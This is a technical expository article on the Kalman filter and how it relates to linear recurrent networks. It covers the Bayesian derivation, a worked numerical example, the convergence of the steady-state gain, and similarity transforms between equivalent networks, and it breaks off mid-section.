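# The Kalman Filter and Linear Recurrent Networks

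## Hidden states, noisy observations and recurrent networks

The Kalman filter is an algorithm for estimating something that changes over time from measurements that contain errors. A standard use is tracking an aircraft by radar. Suppose a radar station measures the distance to an approaching aircraft once a second. The last estimate put the aircraft 10,000 metres away and closing at 200 metres per second, so the next reading should be about 9,800 metres, but it is 9,900. Part of the 100-metre difference is probably radar error, and part may be real, since a headwind could have slowed the aircraft. Ignoring the readings would let the estimate drift away from the aircraft, while copying them would make it jump with every radar error. The Kalman filter moves the estimate part of the way towards each reading, by an amount that depends on how noisy the radar is and how erratically the aircraft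 flies. If the motion is linear and the errors are Gaussian, no other rule has a smaller average squared error.

Like the Kalman filter, a recurrent neural network takes in a sequence one item at a time and keeps a vector of numbers that it updates at each step. When the properties of the tracked system do not change, the filter's update settles into a fixed linear rule, which is the same as a recurrent network without its nonlinear functions. It is harder to determine whether a network trained on data learns the same rule.

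### The model behind the filter

The numbers that describe the system at one moment make up its state, x. For the aircraft these are its distance and the rate at which the distance changes. The radar reports only the distance, so the rate is hidden and has to come from the pattern of successive readings. The linear-Gaussian state-space model puts this into two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

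The matrix A describes how the state would evolve if nothing disturbed it, and w is the disturbance. The matrix C maps the state to what the instrument measures, and v is the instrument's error. The noise terms w and v are Gaussian with mean zero and covariances Q and R, and they are independent of each other and from one step to the next. For the aircraft, A adds one second's worth of the rate to the distance and leaves the rate unchanged, while C keeps the distance and drops the rate. In other fields, the observation can have more dimensions than the state. *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network* (Valente, Ostojic and Pillow, 2021) uses the same two equations for brain recordings, where y is the activity of many neurons and x is a handful of underlying variables.

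The running example is a system in which every quantity is a single number: A = 0.8, C = 1, Q = 1.36 and R = 2. At each step the state shrinks by a fifth and a random push of variance 1.36 moves it. The observation is the state plus an error of variance 2. Once the Kalman filter has settled, it moves its estimate from its prediction halfway to each new observation. The difference between the observation and the filter's prediction of it is called the innovation, and the fraction 0.5 is the gain. In the aircraft problem the gain is a matrix with two entries, because an error in the predicted distance also gives information about the speed.

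The posterior is the probability distribution of the state given the observations. In the linear-Gaussian model, the posterior is Gaussian, so its mean and covariance describe it completely. The Kalman filter computes both.

The estimation task has three versions. Filtering estimates the present state from the observations up to now. Prediction estimates a future state or observation from the same data. Smoothing estimates an earlier state from observations made both before and after it. This is useful for reconstructing a flight path but doesn't help someone who must act during the flight. A recurrent network that predicts the next item in a sequence is doing prediction in this sense, since it has received no later items.

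The mathematics is older than neural networks. Kailath (1974), in *A View of Three Decades of Linear Filtering Theory*, traces step-by-step least-squares estimation back to Gauss, who used it to help astronomers find the asteroid Ceres, a problem in which the unknown quantities stayed constant. Norbert Wiener studied changing signals while working on anti-aircraft fire control. In 1942 he gave the first explicit formulas for the best linear estimate of a randomly varying signal, assuming that its statistics never change and that the record stretches back indefinitely. Extensions to shorter records and changing statistics were complicated and hard to update as data arrived, which became a practical problem in the late 1950s, when tracking stations began to collect readings with every pass of a satellite. Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, described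 the signal by a state model instead of by its covariances, and the solution became a recursion that a digital computer could run. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that the Kalman filter is always causal, whereas Wiener's theory also allows estimates that use later data. Kalman and Bucy (1961), in *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory*, treated continuous time. They showed that a single equation for the error covariance provides all the information needed to design the filter, and that Wiener's solution corresponds to the equilibrium of that equation. Ruslan Stratonovich independently reached the same filter equations in the Soviet Union in 1960. According to Kailath, Kalman thought the algorithm perhaps less important than the accompanying proof that, under mild conditions, the effects of a wrong starting estimate die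 out.

### Recurrent networks

A simple recurrent network that receives the observations y(t) follows the rule

h(t+1) = σ(W h(t) + U y(t))

and its output is V h(t). The vector h is the network's hidden state, and σ is a nonlinear function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, that acts on each component separately. Training sets the weight matrices W, U and V: an optimisation procedure adjusts them, little by little, to reduce the error of the network's predictions on example sequences. (Engineers have also used Kalman filters to train network weights, with the weights in the place of the unknown state, which is a different use.)

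Without σ, the rule becomes h(t+1) = W h(t) + U y(t), and the network is a linear recurrent network. If h starts at zero, h(t+1) is a fixed weighted sum of past observations, U y(t) + WU y(t−1) + W²U y(t−2) and so on. The network can compute only such sums, which is a severe limit in general. It is not a limit for predicting a linear-Gaussian system once the filter has settled, because the best prediction is then a fixed weighted sum of past observations.

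The term "hidden state" can cause confusion because it is used for both x and h. The true state x belongs to the observed system and stays uncertain even after one has seen every observation. The network's h is a memory of the data, and anyone who has the weights and the observations can calculate it exactly. Desbouvries, Petetin and Salaün (2022), in *Expressivity of Hidden Markov Chains vs. Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat this as the main structural difference between recurrent networks and hidden Markov chains, a family of models that includes the linear-Gaussian one. The Kalman filter's estimate of x is like h in this respect, because it is a function of the observations.

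Desbouvries and colleagues also describe two ways to make predictions. One is to model how the data arise and derive the best estimate from that model, as Kalman did. The other is to search a flexible family of functions for one that predicts well, without modelling the data, which is how people normally train recurrent networks. Modelling takes more work at the start, but the same model can then be used to answer new questions without retraining and to calculate how uncertain each answer is. When a trained network matches the Kalman filter, it has learned to compute the same estimate as the first method without being given the model.

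### Words that change meaning between fields

In statistics, inference usually means working out what data imply about something unobserved. For the hidden state of a known model, that means computing the posterior. In machine learning, inference usually means running a trained network. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), which introduced a recurrent layer for language models, reports "fast inference", meaning that the network produces about five times as much output per second as a Transformer, the dominant design for language models. This does not involve a posterior. Running a Kalman filter with the right model is inference in both senses, because the recursion computes the posterior. A trained network does the same only if its weights happen to make it compute the posterior, and showing that requires evidence.

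A recurrence can also be used either to generate data or to compute an estimate from data. The state-space equations generate artificial data when w and v are drawn at random, while a filter takes in real data and produces an estimate. The term "linear RNN" is used for both. Valente and colleagues use it for a generator, y(t+1) = J y(t) + noise, where the network's activity y is the data and J is its connection matrix. The network h(t+1) = W h(t) + U y(t) is an estimator and adds no noise of its own. A claim that linear networks and state-space models are equivalent may therefore be true of estimators but false of generators.

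The worst offender is "state-space model" itself. Gu and Dao concede that the term has come to cover any recurrent process with a latent state, from Kalman filters and hidden Markov models to recurrent networks at large, and they reserve it for one class of neural network layer. In its basic form, after conversion to discrete steps, that layer computes

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t), y(t) = C h(t)

Here x is the input and y the output, but a control engineer would read x as the unknown state and y as the measurement. More importantly, the equations have no noise terms w and v, so nothing in them is random and the layer has no posterior or variance to compute. "State-space layer" is a safer name for it. *KalMamba* (2024), which uses a Mamba network to supply the dynamics for a Kalman filter, distinguishes the two families as deterministic and probabilistic state-space models.

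*Kalman Linear Attention* (Shaj, Barker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes state-space layers from filters by how they treat the input. A state-space layer treats it as a control, a known force that drives the hidden state, so the layer computes a simulation. A filter treats it as a noisy observation of a state that moves on its own, so the filter computes a posterior. The arithmetic may look nearly the same, but the purpose of a filter's gain is to weigh an observation by its reliability, and a control has no reliability to assess.

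### Three levels of agreement

"The network has learned the Kalman filter" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest is that the network makes the same predictions as the filter. This is easy to measure, because the filter's prediction is the average of the next observation given the past. Any other predictor that uses the same past has a mean squared error equal to the filter's plus the mean squared gap between its predictions and the filter's. In the running example the filter's mean squared error is 4, so a network with an error of 4.01 makes predictions that differ from the filter's by about 0.1 in root mean square.

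A stronger claim is that a fixed linear map can recover the filter's estimate of the state from the network's hidden state. The map is necessary because observations do not determine the coordinates of the state. Doubling x in the running example, so that C becomes 0.5 and Q becomes 5.44, leaves the statistics of the observations unchanged, so no network given only observations could tell which version produced them. Such an invertible change of coordinates is called a similarity transform. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, therefore claim agreement with the filter's estimates only up to a similarity transform. This ambiguity is an obstacle for anyone who wants the state in its original units. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Kalman Filtering*, studied algorithms that learn as the data come in. For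 predicting observations, they gave a method whose total squared error exceeds the filter's by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. For estimating the state, they proved that the excess error of any algorithm given only the observations grows at least linearly with the number of steps.

Accurate predictions partly constrain the hidden state. Suppose one aircraft is 10,000 metres away and closing at 200 metres per second, and another is 9,900 metres away and closing at 100. Both should be 9,800 metres away after one second, but after two seconds the first should be at 9,600 metres and the second at 9,700. A network that keeps predicting correctly must hold information that distinguishes the two cases. However, a nonlinear network need not store that information in a form that a linear map can decode.

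The strongest claim is that the network follows the same update rule: apart from a change of coordinates, it carries the old estimate forward and corrects it by the gain times the innovation. Identical predictions do not establish this, and the running example is enough to show why. Write p(t) for the filter's prediction of y(t). The settled filter moves p(t) halfway to the observation and multiplies by 0.8, which comes to

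p(t+1) = 0.4 p(t) + 0.4 y(t)

or, written out in terms of the observations, 0.4 y(t) + 0.16 y(t−1) + 0.064 y(t−2) and so on. Now take a linear recurrent network with ten hidden units that simply stores the last ten observations. At each step W shifts every stored value one place along and discards the oldest, U puts the newest in front, and V forms the weighted sum with the same weights. Starting from zero, after the observations 10, 5 and 0, the filter's successive predictions are 4, 3.6 and 1.44. The ten-unit network also arrives at 1.44, as 0.4 × 0 + 0.16 × 5 + 0.064 × 10. On longer sequences the two differ by 0.4 to the tenth power, about one ten-thousandth, times the prediction that the filter made ten steps earlier.

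The ten-unit network's predictions are practically the same as the Kalman filter's. The network also passes the test of the readable state, since the estimate is a weighted sum of its units. But it has no gain, never computes an innovation, and stores ten numbers where the filter stores one. The two also respond differently to errors in memory. An error added to the filter's stored prediction shrinks to 0.4 of its size at each step and never quite disappears, while an error added to one of the network's stored observations disappears completely within ten steps.

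Sattar and colleagues analyse a related, trained model. Its first layer compresses a window of past data into a hidden vector that approximates the filter's estimate, and it computes this vector at every step without using the previous estimate. They note that the model uses more memory and parameters than the filter, and that its computation differs even though its input-output behaviour is similar.

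## The Kalman filter as exact Bayesian inference

The settled filter of the running example weights past observations by 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on. These weights follow from A, C, Q and R, so nobody has to fit them to data. We can derive them from Bayes' rule and two facts about Gaussian distributions.

Linear maps turn Gaussians into Gaussians. If x is Gaussian with mean m and covariance P, and w is independent Gaussian noise with covariance Q, then Ax + w is Gaussian with mean Am and covariance APAᵀ + Q. Likewise, the observation y = Cx + v is Gaussian with mean Cm and covariance CPCᵀ + R. The pair (x, y) is jointly Gaussian, with covariance PCᵀ between x and y.

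The second fact is that learning one part of a joint Gaussian leaves the other part Gaussian. Let x and y have means a and b, covariances Σxx and Σyy, and cross-covariance Σxy. Once y is known, x has

mean a + Σxy Σyy⁻¹ (y − b)

covariance Σxx − Σxy Σyy⁻¹ Σxyᵀ

The new mean is a linear function of y, and the new covariance does not depend on y. Most of what follows relies on these two properties. *Bayesian Filters via the Stochastic Category* (2026) combines them into a closure property by showing that inverting a linear-Gaussian observation by Bayes' rule, with a Gaussian prior, gives another linear-Gaussian relation.

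Applying the second fact once to the whole record of observations would require inverting a matrix that grows with every step, as Lall points out in *The Kalman filter*. The model makes this unnecessary because the next state depends on the past only through the present state, and each observation depends only on the state at that moment. The posterior for the present state therefore contains all the information about the future that past observations provide, so one can discard the observations themselves.

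### Predict and correct

Write m(t−1) and P(t−1) for the mean and covariance of the posterior after t−1 observations. A raised minus sign marks quantities for time t before y(t) has arrived. The first fact gives the prediction:

m⁻(t) = A m(t−1)

P⁻(t) = A P(t−1) Aᵀ + Q

A carries the old estimate and its uncertainty forward, and Q adds the uncertainty from the new disturbance. When y(t) arrives, the second fact gives the correction, which Särkkä and Svensson (2023), in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, write in five lines:

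e(t) = y(t) − C m⁻(t)

S(t) = C P⁻(t) Cᵀ + R

K(t) = P⁻(t) Cᵀ S(t)⁻¹

m(t) = m⁻(t) + K(t) e(t)

P(t) = P⁻(t) − K(t) S(t) K(t)ᵀ

Here e(t) is the innovation and S(t) is its covariance, which combines uncertainty about the state with measurement error. The gain K(t) is the factor Σxy Σyy⁻¹ from the second fact, which is the slope of a regression of the state on the observation. The last two lines are the posterior mean and covariance. The covariance recursion consists of the lines for P⁻, S, K and P.

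In the aircraft example from the introduction, the predicted distance was 9,800 metres and the radar reading was 9,900. Suppose the predicted distance and the radar error each have variance 900, and the covariance between the distance and its rate of change is 180. Then S is 1,800, and the two entries of the gain are 900/1,800 = 0.5 and 180/1,800 = 0.1. The innovation of 100 metres raises the distance estimate by 50 metres, to 9,850, and lowers the estimated closing speed from 200 to 190 metres per second. The radar did not measure the speed, but the covariance of 180 extends the correction to it.

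Särkkä and Svensson give a similar example with a simulated car, whose state has two position coordinates and two velocities. The position readings had a root-mean-square error of 0.77, compared with 0.43 for the filter's estimates.

Authors define the gain in different ways. Sattar and colleagues, like many control textbooks, multiply K by A, so their gain applies the innovation directly to the prediction of the next state. In the running example, their gain would settle at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

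### The running example by hand

The recursion needs a starting distribution. If the system has been running for a long time before the first observation, its variance has reached a value that one more step leaves unchanged. That value, Σ, satisfies Σ = 0.64 Σ + 1.36, so it is 1.36/0.36 = 3.778. The mean is zero. From there the covariance recursion gives:

| Step | Predicted variance P⁻ | Innovation variance S | Gain K | Posterior variance P |
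|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.778 | 5.778 | 0.654 | 1.308 |
| 2 | 2.197 | 4.197 | 0.523 | 1.047 |
| 3 | 2.030 | 4.030 | 0.504 | 1.007 |
| 4 | 2.005 | 4.005 | 0.501 | 1.001 |
| Settled | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the first row, S = 3.778 + 2 = 5.778, K = 3.778/5.778 = 0.654, and P = 3.778 − 0.654² × 5.778 = 1.308. The next predicted variance is 0.64 × 1.308 + 1.36 = 2.197.

Suppose the first three observations are 3, 1 and 4. The first prediction is 0, so the innovation is 3 and the estimate moves to 0.654 × 3 = 1.96. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a prediction of 1.57 for the second observation. The innovation is −0.57, so the estimate falls by 0.523 × 0.57 to 1.27. The third prediction is 1.02 and the innovation is 2.98, so the estimate rises to 2.52. Since the posterior variance is 1.007, the state lies between about 0.55 and 4.49 with 95% probability. The prediction for the fourth observation is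 2.02.

### The probability of a sequence

The filter also gives the probability density of the observations themselves. The density of a sequence is the density of the first observation, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Each factor is a Gaussian with mean C m⁻(t) and covariance S(t), both of which the filter has already computed. The logarithm of the density is therefore

log p(y(1), …, y(T)) = −½ Σ [ log det(2π S(t)) + e(t)ᵀ S(t)⁻¹ e(t) ]

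where the sum runs over the steps from 1 to T. The terms simply add up because the innovations are independent of one another.

For the observations 3, 1 and 4, the log density is −6.97 under the running example. In a rival model whose state has no memory, with A = 0 and Q = 3.778, each observation on its own has the same variance as before, 5.778, but past observations don't help predict it. The log density under this model is −7.64. The data are therefore about twice as probable under the running example, which is weak evidence for it, as expected from only three observations. With longer records, people use the same calculation to estimate A, C, Q and R by choosing the values that make the data most probable. This determines the parameters only up to a similarity transform.

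The formula also connects the filter to the usual way of training a network. Once S has settled, the first term inside the brackets is constant. If each observation is a single number, as in the running example, the predictions that maximise the likelihood for a given S are then those that minimise the sum of squared innovations. Training a network on squared error minimises the same quantity, but doesn't require the network to output S.

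### Smoothing

Smoothing uses the later observations too. The usual method, the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, runs the filter forward and then works backwards. At each backward step, it corrects the state estimate by a fraction of the amount by which later data changed the estimate of the next state. In the example, the observation of 4 raises the estimate of the second state from 1.27 to 1.89. In the middle of a long record, smoothing reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.81. Smoothing relies on the same principle as filtering. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Gaussian Filtering and Smoothing* (2010) derives both Gaussian filters and smoothers from the means and covariances of joint distributions.

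### Evidence adds precision

The correction looks simpler in terms of precision, the inverse of covariance. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of the state by the probability of the observation given the state. Both are exponentials of quadratic functions, so multiplying them adds the exponents, and the coefficients of the squared terms add too. The result is the information form of the filter:

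P(t)⁻¹ = P⁻(t)⁻¹ + Cᵀ R⁻¹ C

P(t)⁻¹ m(t) = P⁻(t)⁻¹ m⁻(t) + Cᵀ R⁻¹ y(t)

Each observation adds a fixed amount, set by the instrument, to the precision of the estimate. In the running example that amount is 0.5. The first observation raises the precision from 0.265 to 0.765, and inverting 0.765 gives the posterior variance of 1.308 in the table. Once the filter has settled, the prediction and the observation both have precision 0.5, so the estimate is exactly halfway between them. A second instrument with the same error variance, read at the same moment, would add another 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

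Prediction loses precision. Between observations the settled filter's precision falls from 1 to 0.5, because the variance grows from 1 to 2. This step is awkward in the information form, since one has to invert the precision, add Q and invert again. (Some recent network layers compute the precision recursion in parallel over a whole sequence.)

The posterior mean is also the most probable state, because a Gaussian peaks at its mean. It is therefore the x that minimises

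(y − Cx)ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − Cx) + (x − m⁻)ᵀ (P⁻)⁻¹ (x − m⁻)

The first term penalises disagreement with the observation and the second penalises disagreement with the prediction, each in proportion to its precision. In *Neural Kalman Filtering*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2021) minimised an objective of this kind by gradient descent to find a version of the filter that neurons could plausibly run. In simulated tracking of an accelerating body, their method nearly matched the exact filter within five gradient steps per observation. Like the ten-unit network that stored past observations, it never calculates a gain.

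### When the noise is not Gaussian

The derivation so far used Gaussian noise at every step, but Kalman's own derivation did not need it. He obtained the filter by projecting the state onto the space of linear combinations of the observations. Ho and Lee re-derived it from Bayes' rule in 1964. Uhlmann and Julier (2022), in *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter*, argue that the Bayesian version has so dominated textbooks that many engineers wrongly believe the filter requires Gaussian noise. They collected a page of published statements that make this mistake.

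One can see what survives by leaving the gain open. If the filter corrects its prediction with an arbitrary matrix K, the error covariance after the correction is

(I − KC) P⁻ (I − KC)ᵀ + K R Kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. This formula needs only the means and covariances of the noise, and the K that minimises it is the Kalman gain. In the settled running example it reduces to 2(1 − K)² + 2K², which is smallest at K = 0.5. Anderson and Moore (1979) prove the general result for noise of any distribution with the given means and covariances, provided that the noise is uncorrelated over time: among filters of this linear form, the Kalman filter has the smallest error covariance.

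Error increases only slightly when the gain is near its optimal value. In the running example, a filter that always used a gain of 0.4 would have a long-run error variance of 1.052 instead of 1, and its mean squared error in predicting the next observation would be 4.033 instead of 4. A network's gain could therefore be wrong by a fifth and raise its mean squared prediction error by less than 1%.

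Uhlmann and Julier go further and call the filter optimal in mean squared error "without any assumptions of Gaussianity". Without those assumptions, it is guaranteed to be optimal only among linear estimators. Suppose a state is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the instrument's error is either −0.5 or 0.5. The observation is positive exactly when the state is 1, so its sign identifies the state without error. The best linear estimate is 0.8 times the observation, and its mean squared error is 0.2. With Gaussian noise, nonlinear estimation cannot improve on the filter, as the University of Washington's *Stochastic State Estimation (Kalman Filter)* notes.

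Without Gaussian noise, the filter also loses the exact posterior. It still gives the best linear estimate, m(t), and its average squared error, P(t), but these no longer determine the distribution of the state. For example, Uhlmann and Julier point out that a mean and covariance alone are not enough to calculate the probability that a position estimate is within one metre of the truth. They consider this loss acceptable because the exact posterior requires complete knowledge of the noise distributions, which is almost never available in practice. The least-squares version also works with a cautious overestimate of the covariance.

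### The gain does not depend on the observations

Only the filter's equations for e(t) and m(t) contain the data. P⁻, S, K and P depend only on A, C, Q, R and the starting covariance, so they can be calculated for every future step before the first observation arrives. The table for the running example needed no observations. Anderson and Moore write that "no one set of measurements helps any more than any other" to reduce the uncertainty about the state, and that this is unusual in nonlinear filtering.

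Suppose the third observation in the example had been 40 instead of 4. The innovation would have been about 39, or more than 19 standard deviations, and the estimate would have jumped to 20.7, but the posterior variance would still have been 1.007. This posterior is correct if the model is right. If the radar has failed, the filter gives a bad estimate with a small variance. Engineers therefore check the innovations separately. Under the right model, the innovations should be uncorrelated over time and have covariance S(t), so large or correlated innovations suggest that the model is wrong.

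For the comparison with recurrent networks, this property matters more than any other. Substituting the prediction into the correction gives

m(t) = (I − K(t) C) A m(t−1) + K(t) y(t)

Since the gains do not depend on the data, this is a linear recurrence whose coefficients are fixed in advance. A network can hold those coefficients in its weights and carry only the mean from step to step. It doesn't need to store the variance, because the variance is the same for every sequence of observations. Failing to find the variance in a trained network's hidden state is therefore not evidence that the network isn't filtering.

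The property no longer holds when the model's matrices depend on earlier observations. Anderson and Moore discuss learning the coefficients of a model that predicts each output from previous inputs and outputs. The unknown coefficients become the state, and C becomes a row of those past inputs and outputs. The filter equations remain valid, but the gain depends on the data, and the estimate is no longer a linear function of the observations. Särkkä and Svensson describe the least mean squares algorithm, a classical method in signal processing, as an approximation to this kind of Kalman filter. Nonlinear dynamics and systems that switch between regimes also make the uncertainty depend on the data.

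### When the gain settles

Coefficients fixed in advance can still change from step to step, as the gains in the table do. They approach constants if A, C, Q and R are constant and two further conditions hold. Both conditions concern the modes of the system, which are the directions in which A alone multiplies the state by a fixed factor at each step.

The first condition, detectability, is that any mode that cannot be inferred from the observations dies out by itself. The aircraft satisfies it because the speed can be inferred from successive distance measurements. If the radar measured only the speed, the distance would be a hidden mode that does not die out. Errors in the speed estimate would accumulate in the distance estimate, and its variance would grow without limit.

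The second condition, stabilisability, requires that any mode the disturbance w does not affect decays on its own. A constant quantity, with A = 1 and Q = 0, violates this condition. Each observation adds precision and no disturbance reduces it, so the gain falls towards zero roughly as 1/t. The filter becomes a running average of all the observations, which no constant gain can reproduce. Anderson and Moore warn against setting Q to zero merely because one believes a quantity is constant. If the quantity does drift, a filter with a gain near zero cannot follow it.

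Under these conditions, Shimkin (2016), in *The Steady-State Filter*, proves that P⁻(t) converges to the same limit P from every starting covariance. The limit is the only covariance matrix that solves the algebraic Riccati equation:

P = A P Aᵀ − A P Cᵀ (C P Cᵀ + R)⁻¹ C P Aᵀ + Q

This is the covariance recursion with the old and new values set equal. In the running example it becomes P² − 0.64 P − 2.72 = 0, which has solutions 2 and −1.36. A variance can't be negative, so P = 2. Dividing P by the innovation variance of 4 gives the gain of 0.5.

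Shimkin's proof bounds the Kalman filter's covariance above and below by two others that converge to the same limit. Detectability guarantees that some filter with a constant gain has bounded error covariance, and the Kalman filter's covariance is never larger, so it is bounded too. A larger covariance at one step never leads to a smaller one at the next, so a recursion that starts from zero never decreases. Because it is also bounded, it has a limit. In the running example, the gains from this start are 0, 0.405, 0.484 and 0.497, approaching 0.5 from below. The upper bound comes from a filter that always uses the gain corresponding to this limit. Stabilisability ensures that this filter is stable, so its covariance tends to the same limit from any start. The Kalman filter's covariance is never larger than this filter's and never smaller than that of the recursion started from zero, so it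 converges to the same limit.

A stable system, such as the running example with A = 0.8, satisfies both conditions, but stability is not necessary. In Lall's example with six state variables, the variance of the observations keeps growing, while the variance of the filter's prediction errors settles at 18.7.

The Riccati equation can have a solution that gives a stable filter even when stabilisability fails. According to UC Berkeley's *Stationary Kalman Filters* (2016), such a solution exists exactly when the system is detectable and has no mode of constant size that the disturbance cannot reach. But the filter may not converge to that solution from every starting variance. For example, when A = 1.2, Q = 0, C = 1 and R = 2, the state grows by a fifth at each step without any disturbance, and the equation has two solutions, 0.88 and 0. The recursion converges to 0.88 from any positive starting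 variance, and the filter is stable. If the starting variance is exactly zero, it stays at zero, so the gain is also zero and any error in the initial estimate grows forever.

Sattar and colleagues note that convergence is exponentially fast under the standard conditions. In the running example, the distance between the predicted variance and its limit eventually shrinks to 0.16 of its previous size at each step, and by the fourth step the gain is within 0.001 of its final value. In *Approximate Optimal Filter for Linear Gaussian Time-invariant Systems*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2021) point out that the Riccati equation is slow to solve for large systems, since the usual methods take time proportional to the cube of the number of state variables. They instead used reinforcement learning to search for the constant gain, with the model's matrices given. On a simulated problem of estimating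 how far a car slides sideways, they found a gain within 2% of the exact one.

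## The steady-state filter as a linear recurrent network

Once its gain has settled, the Kalman filter multiplies its previous estimate and the new measurement by the same constants at every step and adds the results. A linear recurrent network does the same with its previous state and new input, so a little algebra converts one into the other.

The network h(t+1) = W h(t) + U y(t) has to predict y(t) from h(t) before y(t) arrives. Its hidden state must therefore match the filter's prediction of the state, m⁻(t), and not the corrected estimate m(t). Correcting the prediction with y(t) and carrying the result one step forward gives

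h(t+1) = A [h(t) + K (y(t) − C h(t))] = (A − AKC) h(t) + AK y(t)

The filter predicts that y(t) will be C h(t). The weights are therefore

W = A − AKC, U = AK, V = C

In the running example, W = 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and U = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the network is h(t+1) = 0.4 h(t) + 0.4 y(t), with V = 1.

The aircraft needs two hidden units, one for the distance and one for its rate of change. The gains of 0.5 and 0.1 used earlier are the settled ones if the disturbance has variance 180 in the distance and 18 in the rate. The network is then

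h₁(t+1) = 0.4 h₁(t) + h₂(t) + 0.6 y(t)

h₂(t+1) = −0.1 h₁(t) + h₂(t) + 0.1 y(t)

For the earlier reading of 9,900 metres, the new hidden state is 9,660 and −190, which is the filter's corrected estimate carried forward by one second.

Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, lists this recurrence in a table beside a standard recurrent network, a state-space layer and Mamba. All four update a hidden state by a fixed rule and predict the next item from it. Hardware that can run a stable linear recurrence can also run the steady-state filter. *Spiking Linear Dynamical Systems on Neuromorphic Hardware for Low-Power Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2018) uses this to map the filter onto circuits of artificial spiking neurons.

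### A finite window of observations

Substituting the recurrence into itself n times gives

h(t+1) = U y(t) + WU y(t−1) + … + Wⁿ⁻¹U y(t−n+1) + Wⁿ h(t−n+1)

The last term, the remainder, contains everything the network retains from before the window. In the running example, each weight is 0.4 times the one before, and with a window of five the remainder is 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, times the prediction made five steps earlier. The filter's predictions have variance 3.778 − 2 = 1.778, so dropping the remainder raises the mean squared error only from 4 to 4.0002.

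For a shorter window, using the best weights for that window gives a lower error than cutting off the sum. With a single observation, the cut-off sum has the weight 0.4 and a mean squared error of 4.284, while the best weight, 0.523, gives 4.197. This lower error is the innovation variance at step 2 in the table for the running example, since the filter has then seen exactly one observation. Similarly, the innovation variance at step 4, 4.005, is the lowest error any predictor can reach with three observations. A network with a very short memory can therefore come within a fraction of a percent of the filter on this system, so a low prediction error is weak evidence that a network carries information over many steps.

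However, no finite window is exactly right. The running example's state can be predicted from its previous value alone, but measurement noise makes every past observation slightly useful. Barnett and Seth (2015) warn in *Granger causality for state space models* that additive noise generally has this effect. An exact regression on past observations then needs infinitely many terms, while a recurrence needs only a few numbers.

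How fast the remainder shrinks depends on W, which can shrink it even when A does not shrink the state. The aircraft's A preserves its state from one step to the next, but the eigenvalues of its W have absolute value 0.71. *On-Line Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kozdoba, Marecek and colleagues, 2018) proves that, whether or not A is stable, the influence of old observations decays exponentially if the state can be worked out from enough noiseless observations and the disturbance reaches every direction of the state. The proof measures influence in units of the predicted covariance and shows that the squared influence falls at each step by at least the share of that covariance due to fresh disturbance. In the running example, fresh disturbance makes up 1.36 of the predicted variance of 2, or 68%, so at most 32% of the squared influence survives each step. The actual figure is 0.4²,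 or 16%.

Without any disturbance, the influence of past observations may not decay. Kozdoba and colleagues give an example in which the forecast depends equally on all past observations, as it does when the filter averages repeated measurements of a constant.

The remainder is the factor multiplied by the earlier hidden state, so it can be large even when the factor is small. Suppose the aircraft was 10,000 metres away and closing at 200 metres per second at the start of a window of five readings. Dropping the remainder would put the predicted distance wrong by about 2,300 metres, because it amounts to treating the hidden state at the start of the window as zero. For this reason, the bound that Sattar and colleagues prove for the remainder includes the size of the state estimate. That size can keep growing when the system does not decay, so they lengthen the window in proportion to the logarithm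 of the record's length.

### Many networks for one filter

The similarity transforms from the introduction apply to the network's weights too. For any invertible matrix T, define a new hidden state T h(t) and change the weights to

W′ = T W T⁻¹, U′ = T U, V′ = V T⁻¹

The new network makes exactly the same predictions. With a single unit, as in the running example, the transform only changes the unit's scale.

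With two units, it can also mix quantities. An aircraft network can store the predicted distance one second ahead in one unit and the distance two seconds ahead, assuming no further disturbance, in the other:

h₁(t+1) = −0.6 h₁(t) + h₂(t) + 0.6 y(t)

h₂(t+1) = −1.7 h₁(t) + 2 h₂(t) + 0.7 y(t)

Starting from 9,800 and 9,600, a reading of 9,900 produces 9,660 and 9,470. The first number matches the earlier network, and subtracting it from the second gives the rate, −190. Neither unit holds the speed by itself, but together they encode it just as precisely. Under other transforms, both units would hold mixtures with no simple physical description. Failing to find a speed in any single unit therefore doesn't show that the network failed to estimate it.

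If two networks make the same predictions with the smallest possible number of units, one of these invertible transforms always converts one network into the other, by a theorem from systems theory that Desbouvries and colleagues cite. The two-unit aircraft network has eight weights, but its predictions determine only four independent numbers. Larger networks can also differ in other ways. They can include units that never affect the output, or they can store old observations separately, like the ten-unit network in the introduction.

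This freedom to mix units is peculiar to linear networks. Albertini and Sontag show in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* that when a recurrent network applies a nonlinear function such as the hyperbolic tangent to each unit, its input-output behaviour determines its weights, outside exceptional cases, up to reordering the units and flipping their signs. The function acts on each unit separately, so a general mixture of units would change the result.

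A fair comparison between a trained linear network and the filter should therefore use quantities that a similarity transform does not change. These include the weights on past observations (VU, VWU, VW²U and so on) and, if the network has no surplus units, the eigenvalues of W. In the running example, the single eigenvalue should be 0.4. To estimate a system from data, *A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification* (2023) likewise first estimates the weights that link past to future, then recovers the matrices up to a similarity transform. *Online Learning of the Kalman Filter with Logarithmic Regret* (2020) shows how to predict the state in its original units when the map from state to future observations is already known.

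### From a network back to a process

So far the filter came first and the network followed. The conversion also works in reverse, for weights that nobody derived from a model. Take any linear recurrent network, draw independent Gaussian errors e(t) with mean zero and covariance S, and use the network's weights to generate data:

h(t+1) = (W + UV) h(t) + U e(t)

y(t) = V h(t) + e(t)

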